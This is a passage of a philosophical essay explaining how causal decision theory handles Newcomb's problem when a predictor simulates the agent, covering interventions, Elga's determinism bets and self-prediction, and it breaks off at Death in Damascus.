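# How causal decision theory represents an agent's own policy when a predictor simulates it

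## Causal graphs, choices and a predictor that runs a copy of the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its main versions agree that the agent should take an option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it comes about if the agent takes the option. The versions disagree about how these probabilities should depend on the option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the dependence must be causal in causal decision theory, so what counts is what the option would bring about. In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own act as evidence about the world and chooses the act that would be the best news.

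The two readings usually give the same number. They can differ when somebody has forecast the agent's choice and arranged the agent's situation accordingly. The case is more puzzling if the forecaster made the prediction by running a copy of the agent's decision procedure. Unlike in ordinary cases, a causal decision theorist then has to decide which item in the causal order is the agent's choice. The theory's advice depends on whether the choice is the act, the policy that produces the act, or the output of an algorithm that ran once in the agent and once in the copy.

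### Acts, policies and states

An act, written D, is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy, written Π, is the rule that maps the agent's observations to acts. For example, if the agent's policy is to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, and rain is forecast this Tuesday, then its act on Tuesday is taking an umbrella.

An agent that faces one decision and has nothing informative to observe has exactly one deterministic policy per act, and it is tempting to treat the two as the same thing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, nonetheless give the act and its rule separate variables. They have good reason to, since a policy can exist long before the act, and somebody else can read it or copy it in the meantime. (Their policies are deterministic. To model an agent that randomises, they let it observe a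 coin toss, or some other source of randomness, before it acts.)

The traditional way to lay out a decision is a table with acts as rows and states as columns. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, follows the philosopher James Joyce in taking states to be the conditions outside the agent's control that, together with the act, determine the outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the states must be independent of the acts. A table that sets a student's acts "study" and "party" against the states "the test feels hard" and "the test feels easy" fails this condition, because studying changes how hard the test feels. The student can fix the table by using the difficulty of the questions instead. But the method assumes we already know what the agent controls, and Barnett observes that decision theories disagree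 about this.

### Seeing and setting

A causal graph makes such presuppositions explicit. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another stands for a direct causal influence. Following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the graph's real commitments are its missing arrows, because each one is a claim that there is no direct influence, whereas an arrow marks only a possible one.

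If the unobserved background factors are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables breaks up into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents (pa):

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(vᵢ | paᵢ)

The formula alone does not determine which way the arrows run. Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell's Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses a two-variable example with an arrow from fire to smoke. An arrow from smoke to fire fits the same joint distribution once the probabilities are recalculated. But putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not affect the fire. The direction of the arrow represents this difference, which cannot be derived from the probabilities. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe their subject as the study of the effects of interventions.

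Two operations on such a graph do most of the work from here on. Conditioning on X = x means keeping only the cases in which X has the value x and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one. This is how one learns from an observation, and what one learns can run against the arrows, from effects back to causes. Intervening, written do(X = x), means setting X from outside. It cuts the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the formula, the factor for X simply drops out, which gives the truncated product:

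Pr(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ Pr(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X,

for combinations of values in which X = x. All other combinations get probability zero. It follows that an intervention can alter the probabilities of X's descendants and of nothing else.

Pearl's everyday example is a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains, and both of these influence whether the grass is wet. To put numbers on it, suppose that half the days of the year fall in the dry season, and that the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of the others. A neighbour who looks over the fence and *sees* it running should conclude that this is probably the dry season:

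Pr(dry | on) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

A neighbour who *turns the sprinkler on* learns nothing about the season from doing so. The intervention removes the factor Pr(on | season) from the product, so Pr(dry | do(on)) stays at 0.5. The grass gets wet in either case.

The season here is a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together even though neither affects the other. The textbook chapter *Intervention* gives the standard example of ice cream sales and drownings in pools, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Closing the ice cream stands would therefore not prevent drownings.

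### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

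| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor must be 99% accurate among people who take one box and, separately, 99% accurate among people who take both. Overall accuracy of 99% is not enough, because a predictor with no insight into anyone could achieve it by always forecasting one-boxing in a population where 99% of people take one box. Barnett secures both rates with a track record in which the predictor has dealt with a hundred people who took one box and a hundred who took both, and misjudged one person in each group.

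With utility equal to dollars, the evidential calculation conditions on the act:

E[U | D = one-box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | D = two-box] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, by a margin of $979,000. The expected values of the two acts are the baseline for every other calculation on the problem. They do not depend on the agent's prior probability of one-boxing, provided it gave each act some chance, because conditioning on an act of probability zero is undefined.

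The preference for one box also doesn't require a very accurate predictor, only one slightly better than a coin flip. Let *a* be the predictor's accuracy with agents who take both boxes and *b* its accuracy with agents who take one. One-boxing is worth *b* millions, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *a*) millions plus a thousand. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever *a* + *b* exceeds 1.001, which means the average of the two accuracies exceeds 0.5005.

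### Prediction by simulation

Nothing so far explains how the predictor works, and such an accurate predictor may seem unrealistic. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) supplied a mechanism by removing everything inessential from Newcomb's problem.

Lewis begins with three facts about the agent's position. First, the agent can take a thousand or leave it. Second, it may also get a million, but nothing it does now affects whether it will. Third, it gets the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that it will leave the thousand. Lewis then asks how much of the third fact matters. The forecast need not come before the choice. An early forecast conveniently ensures that the choice cannot affect it, but a simultaneous or later one would serve equally well as long as the choice still had no influence on it. Nobody needs to believe the forecast, or even think of it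 as one, since a machine could fill the box automatically. The problem requires only that the million depend on the result of some process, and that this result *could* warrant a prediction of what the agent does.

Lewis thinks the best example of such a process is simulation. Someone makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watches whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, provided its workings correspond to the agent's in the respects that bear on the decision. By the arithmetic above, even a quite unreliable replica is good enough for evidential and causal reasoning to conflict (the 0.5005 is Lewis's own figure).

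From this, Lewis concludes that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same situation. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. If the second prisoner is enough like the first, the second prisoner's choice serves as the prediction, and the payoffs are the same as Newcomb's. Later philosophers have disputed whether the two problems are really the same, partly because the prisoners and Newcomb's agent may differ in what they are in a position to know. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that dispute, because it needs only the much less contested claim that running a copy is a way of predicting. Barnett concludes from this claim that a decision theory should count a link to a predictor as relevant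 to the choice exactly when it counts a link to a simulation as relevant.

Lewis rejected one-boxing. He held that the agent should take the thousand however faithful the replica, because taking it does not change whether the million is there. So the use of a simulation does not by itself favour one-boxing or two-boxing, but it does make the predictor more realistic for some agents. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas an AI system has source code or model weights that others can duplicate or inspect, which is why MacDermott and colleagues expect such systems to face Newcomb-like situations often.

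### Which variable does the agent set?

Newcomb's problem needs five variables: the policy Π, the act D, the prediction P, the content of the opaque box B, and the payoff U. The policy causes the act. The policy also causes the prediction, because the policy is what the predictor examines or copies. The prediction fills the box, and the act and the box together fix the payoff. Written with arrows:

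Π → D, Π → P, P → B, D → U, B → U

Barnett adds one node to this structure, an independent cause of the prediction that represents whether the predictor gets it right. Without that node, the arrow from Π to P includes the 1% chance of error. If the predictor simulates the agent, the arrow represents a chain of events. The predictor copies the policy, presents the copy with two boxes, observes what the copy does, and fills the real box to match. The error can come from a flaw in the copy or in the scene presented to it.

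The graph has no arrow from D to P. The act and the prediction agree 99% of the time, but taking both boxes does not change the prediction, and MacDermott and colleagues add that changing the prediction would not change the act either. Since neither causes the other, a graph whose arrows all stand for causes needs a common cause to account for the match. This also explains the $990,000. Learning that D is one-boxing reveals that Π is the one-boxing policy, which makes a one-boxing prediction, and therefore a full box, 99% likely. The inference runs backwards along the arrow from policy to act and then forwards through the prediction, just as the neighbour reasoned back from the sprinkler to the season.

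Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by setting a variable instead of conditioning on it, so we have to specify which variable the agent sets. The standard version sets the act, D. This cuts the arrow from the agent's policy, Π, to D, so the probability that the box is full stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. If the agent sets Π instead, the arrows from Π to the act and to the prediction both stay in place. One can also treat Π and the copy's policy as the output of a single algorithm, and let the agent set that output wherever the algorithm runs.

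The chapter *Intervention* calls this a question about the locus of choice, and credits its picture of the problem to Kenny Easwaran's 2021 classification of Newcomb problems. A person's physiology shapes their character, their character shapes their plans, and their plans lead to acts. A Newcomb predictor reads something earlier in this chain than the act, such as character. People seem to have the most control over their acts and less over each earlier stage, but they have some control even over their physiology and character, since regular exercise changes a body and repeated choices change a character. According to the chapter, where one places the choice in this chain largely determines which decision theory one arrives at.

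Intervening at either end of the chain raises a problem. An agent that sets D as if from outside treats its act as independent of the policy that produces it, which is odd if its current deliberation is that policy at work. Setting Π raises a problem of timing. The predictor made its copy before the agent walked in, so the box's contents depended on the policy the agent had then, and it is not obvious how a choice made now could affect that earlier policy.

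## Intervening on the act

Act-level causal decision theory, the standard version, recommends the act *d* with the highest expected utility under do(D = d), given what the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem the agent has observed nothing that bears on the opaque box, so the calculation uses its prior probabilities unchanged.

### The calculation

For the graph of Newcomb's problem, the joint probability is a product of five factors:

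Pr(Π) × Pr(D | Π) × Pr(P | Π) × Pr(B | P) × Pr(U | D, B)

Under do(D = d) the second factor drops out. Let *r* be the agent's prior probability that its own policy is to one-box. The predictor reads either policy correctly 99% of the time, so the prior probability *q* that the box is full is

q = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.01 + 0.98r

The act appears nowhere in this expression. Whichever act the agent sets, the box is full with probability *q*, and the two values are

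E[U | do(D = one-box)] = q × $1,000,000

E[U | do(D = two-box)] = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of *q*. The agent may revise *r*, a probability about its own choice, while it deliberates, but no revision changes this ranking.

| Probability that the policy is one-boxing (r) | Probability that the box is full (q) | Value of setting one-boxing | Value of setting two-boxing |
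|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The evidential theorist's two figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, also appear in this table, but on different rows, because conditioning on an act means using the row for the policy that the act reveals. Intervening on the act leaves the agent's original row in place.

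The predictor is no longer 99% accurate once the intervention cuts the act off from its causes. Under do(D = one-box), the forecast matches the act with probability *q*, and under do(D = two-box) it matches with probability 1 − *q*. These two accuracies always sum to 1, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the sum exceeds 1.001. A predictor that ignored the agent and tossed a coin would have the same sum. The forum post *Decision theory* concludes that anyone programming such an agent has to give it a probability distribution over the prediction that is independent of what the agent actually chooses.

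The $991,000 in the bottom row is the expected payoff of taking both boxes when the agent is certain that its policy is to one-box and the predictor's copy has almost certainly taken one box. The agent would be departing from the policy that the predictor simulated, and its own model gives this combination probability zero. The intervention can value it only because it deletes the factor Pr(D | Π). This is partly an advantage, since an agent should be able to assess an act that it is sure it won't take, and conditioning cannot do this. But such departures also dominate the calculation when the agent is unsure of its policy. In the middle row, about 99% of the $501,000 comes from cases in which the agent takes both boxes although its policy, like the copy's, is to take one.

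### Counterfactuals, dependency hypotheses and imaging

Causal decision theorists used these numbers before they had causal graphs. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do this, that outcome would follow". Stern (2016) explains in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* that these counterfactuals must not backtrack. They run only from causes to effects, so the agent may not reason that if it took one box, the predictor would have foreseen that choice.

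Lewis's version, from 1981, uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent weights each by its credence C and adds up:

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A, K), taken over every K

Two groups of dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, with weight *q*, the box is full whatever the agent does, and in the other, with weight 1 − *q*, it is empty whatever the agent does. This gives the same two values as before. The weights do not depend on the act, and Lewis argued that they need not. If an act could influence which dependency hypothesis is true, then a fuller hypothesis that included this influence would be true whatever the agent did, and would be the real dependency hypothesis.

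Brian Skyrms's version is close to Lewis's but uses hypotheses about objective chance. James Joyce's starts from the idea of supposing an act subjunctively, as opposed to learning that one has performed it. An operation called imaging formalizes this kind of supposing, and Fusco (2023) illustrates it with an example in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Learning that you own a Rolex should make you more confident that you are rich, but supposing that you *bring it about* that you own one should make you less confident, because a Rolex costs a lot of money. Imaging changes probabilities only through the act's causal effects. If the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of its acts, the state's probability does not change, so the probability that the box is full stays at *q*. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, shows that in causal models without cycles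 the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. Fusco says it is an open question whether all the definitions of imaging in the literature are equivalent.

Stern takes up an old complaint by Ellery Eells that gives one reason to prefer graphs to counterfactuals. People who believe that smoking and cancer share a genetic cause reason that they cannot change their genes, so the gene is irrelevant to whether they should smoke. They do this without first settling the semantics of counterfactuals. A theory built on counterfactuals may therefore give the causal theorist's answer for the wrong reason, while a graph represents the causal facts directly.

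### Whether a choice is an intervention

The do-operator is a mathematical operation that anyone can apply to any node. Saying that an agent intervenes on its act by choosing is a further claim. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists depends on this claim. They distinguish conditioning on an event E from conditioning on an action I that brings E about.

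To represent such an action, we add a variable I to the graph with an arrow into D. This variable must influence the others only through D and be independent of D's other causes. One of its values leaves D to its usual causes, and each of the others forces a particular act. Because I is independent of the policy, learning that it has forced one-boxing is no evidence about the policy or the forecast. Causal and evidential theorists can then use the same formula for conditional expected utility, but they differ over whether to condition on I or D. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) says that an agent who follows this formula gets the causal theorist's advice if she represents herself as intervening and the evidential theorist's advice if she does not.

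Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, uses the same notion of an intervention and extends the analysis to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. Stern also finds a more modest thesis in Hitchcock's work, that a causal model of a decision problem makes explicit both the causal structure one assumes and the question one is asking. This thesis could hold even if choices are not interventions.

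The proposal runs into trouble when the agent is unsure which causal model is right. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* builds a small example on a point of Stern's. An agent divides its credence equally between two hypotheses. On the first, the intervention I and some desirable outcome O each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second each has a chance of 0.1. On both hypotheses I and O are independent. Before choosing, the agent gives O a probability of 0.5. But I is nine times as likely on the first hypothesis, so conditioning on I raises that hypothesis to 0.9, and the probability of O rises with it:

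Pr(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An agent that maximises expected utility conditional on its intervention would therefore intervene to get good news about O, although it is certain that I has no effect on O. Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this by returning to Lewis's formula. Each dependency hypothesis is now a graph paired with a set of chances, and the agent weights these hypotheses by its unconditional credences. In the example, the weights stay at one half each, and the probability of O stays at 0.5.

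Pearl holds that, as a matter of common sense, agents should always regard their choices as interventions. Stern's candidate for the intervention in an actual agent is the intention the agent forms by deliberating. He holds that the agent should regard this intention as an intervention only if it believes that its act has causes outside the graph that are independent of those inside it, and that the intention is one of these independent causes.

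When the predictor runs a copy of a deterministic policy, the first belief is false. The policy fixes the act, and the 1% of errors arise on the predictor's side, so the agent has no leftover cause of D to use. Stern makes the same point with a predictor who errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, since the agent can't use those errors to make itself an exception. On his view, such an agent should condition on what it does and take one box.

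The blog post adds that an event can count as an intervention even if the agent has no control over it. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles might sometimes cause it to take one box. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention, but it would be absurd to assess one-boxing by imagining that they had occurred. The post also objects that a decision theory should not presuppose libertarian free will, since few people believe that robots have it and robots still face decisions.

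An agent might also be unsure whether it is intervening. Stern imagines a hundred people, ten of whom have libertarian free will without knowing it, who face a predictor that errs only on those ten. The obvious remedy is to average the causal and the evidential values, weighted by the agent's credence *c* that it is intervening. With the 99% predictor, both boxes then come out ahead only if

c × $1,000 > (1 − c) × $979,000

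which requires *c* to exceed 979/980, or about 99.9%. Even slight doubt about one's power to intervene would favour one box.

Stern rejects the simple average, however, because it lets in irrelevant correlations. His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a Halloween costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and an obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and unpopularity at school. Moriah may wonder whether the obsession caused her intention, but she knows that iron deficiency did not. Under the simple average she still has to worry about fatigue, because the average conditions on her skin colour. Stern's final version instead conditions on the agent's intention, allowing for whatever causes she thinks it may have. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, nearly all decision theorists think that someone who enjoys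 smoking should smoke. A drawback of Stern's theory is that it gives her some reason to abstain if she suspects that the gene has shaped her intention.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* concludes that causal decision theory doesn't need the premise that choosing is an intervention. By the time the agent chooses, the prediction is no longer a matter of chance. The agent should therefore consider one causal model in which the predictor has certainly forecast one-boxing and another in which it has certainly forecast two-boxing. Within each model the agent can condition on its act, and taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more. Stern reaches the opposite verdict for some predictors because his models leave the forecast a matter of chance that varies with the agent's intention. So the case for two-boxing depends less on what a choice is than on giving the contents of the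 box a fixed probability because the agent can no longer affect them.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument against fixing that probability appeals to the results. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, reported the taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People who take one box go home with $990,000 on average, and people who take both go home with $11,000.
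2. Both groups want only money, and they face the same problem with the same information.
3. If people who want only money face the same problem, and one way of choosing reliably earns them more than another, then it is the more rational way.
4. So it is more rational to take one box.

Two-boxers accept the first premise. Joyce disputes the second, arguing that one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them better options. Barnett's track record of two hundred people illustrates Joyce's point.

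| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who took one box | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $0 |
| 100 people who took both | 1 person, $1,001,000 | 99 people, $1,000 each |

Almost every one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while almost every two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000. Among people with the same options, who are in the same column, those who took both boxes earned $1,000 more. The averages in the first premise compare people in different columns, so they don't show that one-boxing makes people rich, just as the correlation between ice cream sales and drownings doesn't show that ice cream is dangerous.

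This argument seems to me to defend the act only if one already agrees that the column is part of the agent's circumstances. One-boxers will say that people are in the left-hand column because of how they choose, so their better options belong in the comparison. The track record shows which policy it was better to have when the predictor made its copy, but the two sides dispute whether this bears on what to do now. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, which Lewis called "one more piece of two-boxist doctrine that one-boxers may consistently deny".

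### Betting on deterministic laws

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together entail everything the agent does. Had the agent acted otherwise, either the past or the laws would have been different. The philosopher Cian Dorr asks which would have been different if someone who did not blink a moment ago had blinked, and either answer sounds strange.

Arif Ahmed, and later Adam Elga in "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022), turned this puzzle into a challenge to causal decision theory. The challenge consists of two bets, which Fusco sets out in detail. In both, the agent either raises its hand or keeps it down. Let L be a deterministic theory of the laws, and suppose the agent is 95% confident that L is true.

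- **The first bet.** Raising the hand pays $2,000 if L is true. Keeping it down pays $2,000 if L is false.
- **The second bet.** Let H be the broadest description of the universe's initial conditions that, together with L, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and another $1,000 if it keeps its hand down.

It seems the agent should raise its hand in the first bet, since it is confident of L. The second bet is a Newcomb problem in which H corresponds to the full box. The agent cannot influence the initial conditions of the universe, so a causal decision theorist keeps the hand down and collects the extra $1,000.

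No way of supposing the acts gives both answers. If L is true, the agent raises its hand exactly when H is true. This rules out L and H both being true with the hand down, and L being true and H false with the hand up. Elga assumes that these two combinations keep probability zero under any supposition.

If the agent holds the laws fixed, L has probability 95% whichever act it supposes. When it supposes that its hand is up, L requires H, so H is at least 95% likely. When it supposes that its hand is down, H can be true only if L is false, so H is at most 5% likely. In the second bet, raising the hand is then worth at least $950,000 and keeping it down at most $51,000, so the agent raises its hand, in effect taking one box.

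If the agent instead holds the past fixed, it gets the second bet right and the first one wrong. If H is true, the hand can stay down only if L is false, so keeping it down is sure to win. If H is false, the hand can go up only if L is false, so raising it is sure to lose. Keeping the hand down never does worse than raising it, so the agent has no reason to bet on the laws, even though it is 95% confident in them.

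Elga's proof covers the intermediate cases. Raising the hand is better in the first bet only if L is more probable with the hand up than not-L is with the hand down. With the hand up, L is at most as probable as H. With the hand down, not-L is at least as probable as H. So H must be more probable supposing the hand goes up than supposing it stays down. The agent will therefore raise its hand in the second bet too, if the large prize is big enough relative to the small one.

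Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that it shows that the causal decision theorist is making a mistake. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates both bets with the same probabilities. But an agent's beliefs about what the laws predict it will do depend on what it expects to do, and the prizes affect those expectations. She illustrates this with a Hoboken resident who can stay home or take a free bus to Secaucus, and who starts out 75% confident that an excellent predictor has forecast staying.

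In Fusco's first problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast going. Staying is worth $7.50 in expectation and going $3.75, so the resident stays, becoming more confident in the process that the money is in Hoboken. In the second problem, the predictor has paid $20 into the resident's bank account if it forecast staying, and another $5 is available in Secaucus either way. Going is always worth $5 more, so the resident goes, becoming more confident that the predictor forecast Secaucus. The same starting beliefs lead to different choices, each of which is best given the resident's final beliefs. Elga's proof shows that no single set of final beliefs can support both of his bets, but Fusco argues that the agent need not have the same final beliefs in each.

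An agent that faces both of Elga's bets at once can have only one set of final beliefs, but Fusco argues that combining the prizes creates a new decision problem. The $2,000 from the first bet can outweigh the extra $1,000 from the second, so keeping the hand down is no longer better in every state, and causal decision theory is not already committed to recommending it.

This reply explains how the two choices can differ, but I doubt that it justifies the verdict on the first bet. In the New Jersey cases, the resident can hold the forecast fixed and imagine going to either town without changing what the prizes depend on, but in Elga's first bet the prize depends on the laws. With H held fixed, keeping the hand down never does worse, however confident the agent is in H or L, so a change of belief during deliberation cannot alter that result. To get both verdicts, the agent would have to hold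 the laws fixed in one bet and the past fixed in the other, and would need a reason for the switch. Fusco grants the verdict on the first bet for the sake of argument and takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different.

Joyce offers another defence of causal decision theory in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He argues that if L is true, one of the agent's two options is impossible, although the agent doesn't know which, so it doesn't face a real decision. It should therefore consider only the cases in which L is false, which means keeping its hand down when it faces both bets together. Fusco is somewhat sympathetic to this argument on a strict reading of determinism, but she adds that an agent that can become confident of either act at will can also choose which of its options it justifiably believes to be impossible. Stern, discussing a perfect predictor, thinks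 that the agent has a real decision even when the past has settled its act. He argues that it is already either true or false that a person will do a given thing in five minutes, and that she can still deliberate about whether to do it because she doesn't yet know whether she will.

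## What the agent believes about its own choice while deliberating

Act-level causal decision theory disconnects the act from the policy, but the agent's beliefs about its policy still affect the calculation, because the agent needs a probability for the prediction and the prediction depends on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability that the box is full is q = 0.01 + 0.98r, where *r* is its probability that its own policy is to one-box. If there is only one decision and the policy is deterministic, the agent's belief about its policy amounts to a belief about what it will do.

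In Newcomb's problem, this belief doesn't affect which act is best, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *r* is, but in other problems the best act changes with *r*. Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign a probability to its own choice while it is still deliberating.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that an adequate decision model assigns no subjective probabilities to the agent's own acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. Isaac Levi later defended the same thesis with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn considers someone who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn interprets this as a forecast about circumstances. The speaker doubts that it will be warm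 enough, or that anyone will offer him a thousand marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place.

Spohn's simpler argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its choice. The agent ranks its acts by what it expects to result from them and how much it likes those results, then takes the act it ranks highest, however probable that act was. Nobody could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices or preferences, so there is no reason to include them in a theory of choice and preference.

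Spohn also argues from betting. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.45, then $90 should be a fair price for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains. Bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives the example of an agent that would do A instead of B only for a net gain of more than $4. On Spohn's reasoning, the agent should buy a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if it does A, since it can then do A and gain $5. It should refuse a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, since a $2 gain isn't enough for it to do A. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so no ratio of price to prize separates the good bets from the bad ones, and if a probability is a betting ratio, the agent has no probability for A.

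Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket on A is different from deciding to do A, so the agent should buy only if it is certain that it will do A. That certainty would have to come from confidence in its own rationality, and the agent would then be assigning probability one to its own act.

He finds a better version of the argument. A large enough bet on A gives the agent a reason to do A, so merely offering the bet makes A more probable. A betting ratio can't measure a probability that the offer changes. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes that bets are the wrong instrument here, not that there is nothing to measure. (A hot thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of water, but the water had a temperature beforehand.)

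Rabinowicz describes a way to bet on an act A that wouldn't change the agent's probability of doing A. The agent agrees to either buy or sell a ticket on A at a fixed price, whichever the other party demands. Because it has no idea which that will be, agreeing gives it no motive for or against A. If the ticket pays $100 when the agent does A and the price is $60, buying is worth 100P(A) − 60 and selling is worth 60 − 100P(A). An agent that judges the deal by the worse of these two values will accept only if P(A) is exactly 0.6. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance about the other party hardly ever occurs, so the arrangement gives act probabilities some connection to betting but isn't a practical way to measure them.

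Levi's argument starts from the claim that if an agent is certain it won't take an option, that option is not open to it. Suppose A is better than B, and a ticket that costs $100 pays $100 if the agent does A. Doing A with the ticket is as good as doing A without it, so the agent should be willing to pay full price, which implies that its probability for A is one. Only the best options would then be open to it, and a theory of rational choice could never rule out an open option. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its own options. But he evaluates buying the ticket only in combination with doing A. Rabinowicz compares the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes.

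In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi restates part of his view in terms of full belief. An agent choosing among options should regard each as a serious possibility, and a serious possibility can have probability zero.

Levi used his thesis against causal decision theory, which he thought required deliberating agents to predict their own acts. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce denies that the theory requires this and argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce also thinks that an agent can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about it. He argues that these beliefs tend to make themselves true, which explains how an agent can predict an act and still be free to choose it.

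Spohn's point that act probabilities have no role is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that an agent must give them up. As Rabinowicz observes, an agent may have had good evidence an hour ago about what it would do now, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. The probabilities may even save the agent effort, because it can avoid thinking hard about options it is unlikely to take. A defender of the thesis could say that one part of the mind forecasts, another chooses, and the forecast never reaches the second part. Rabinowicz asks why the second part shouldn't have the forecast if it does no harm there. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests further theoretical roles for these probabilities.

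### What the thesis would leave of a predictor problem

If the thesis is right, the agent loses more than *r*. Spohn points out that an event whose probability depends on the act can't have an unconditional probability either, because one could use it to calculate the probability of the act. For any event E that is more or less likely given A than given not-A,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

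In Newcomb's problem this becomes *r* = (*q* − 0.01)/0.98. An agent that thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty (*q* = 0.5) has in effect given one-boxing a probability of one half (*r* = 0.5). An agent with no *r* therefore has no *q* and can't start the act-level calculation.

The agent can still have probabilities conditional on its acts. The predictor's 99% accuracy for each act is a probability of this kind, and the evidential calculation needs nothing else. (Richard Jeffrey's standard version of evidential decision theory does assign probabilities to acts, and Spohn rejects it for that reason. Rabinowicz thinks a weaker version could do without them.)

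However, the agent must be careful about conditioning in the other direction, from the box's contents to its own choice. Suppose it also believes that it will one-box with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if the box is empty. Together with the predictor's accuracy, these probabilities imply that *r* is 0.5. Barnett's track record, with a hundred people of each kind, has exactly these rates, so an agent that regards itself as a random draw from that record has already assigned probability 0.5 to one-boxing.

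Causal decision theorists who accept the thesis can use only arguments that don't depend on *q*. They have such an argument for Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better in either state, but not for problems where each act is better in a different state.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper contains the standard case of this kind. A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, names one of the two cities based on a forecast of where she will be. She survives if and only if she goes to the other city. Suppose the forecast is 99% accurate for travellers to either city.

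The causal graph is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Death's book in place of the box. Death may have written the entry after watching a copy of the traveller choose a city, and nothing she does now can change the entry.

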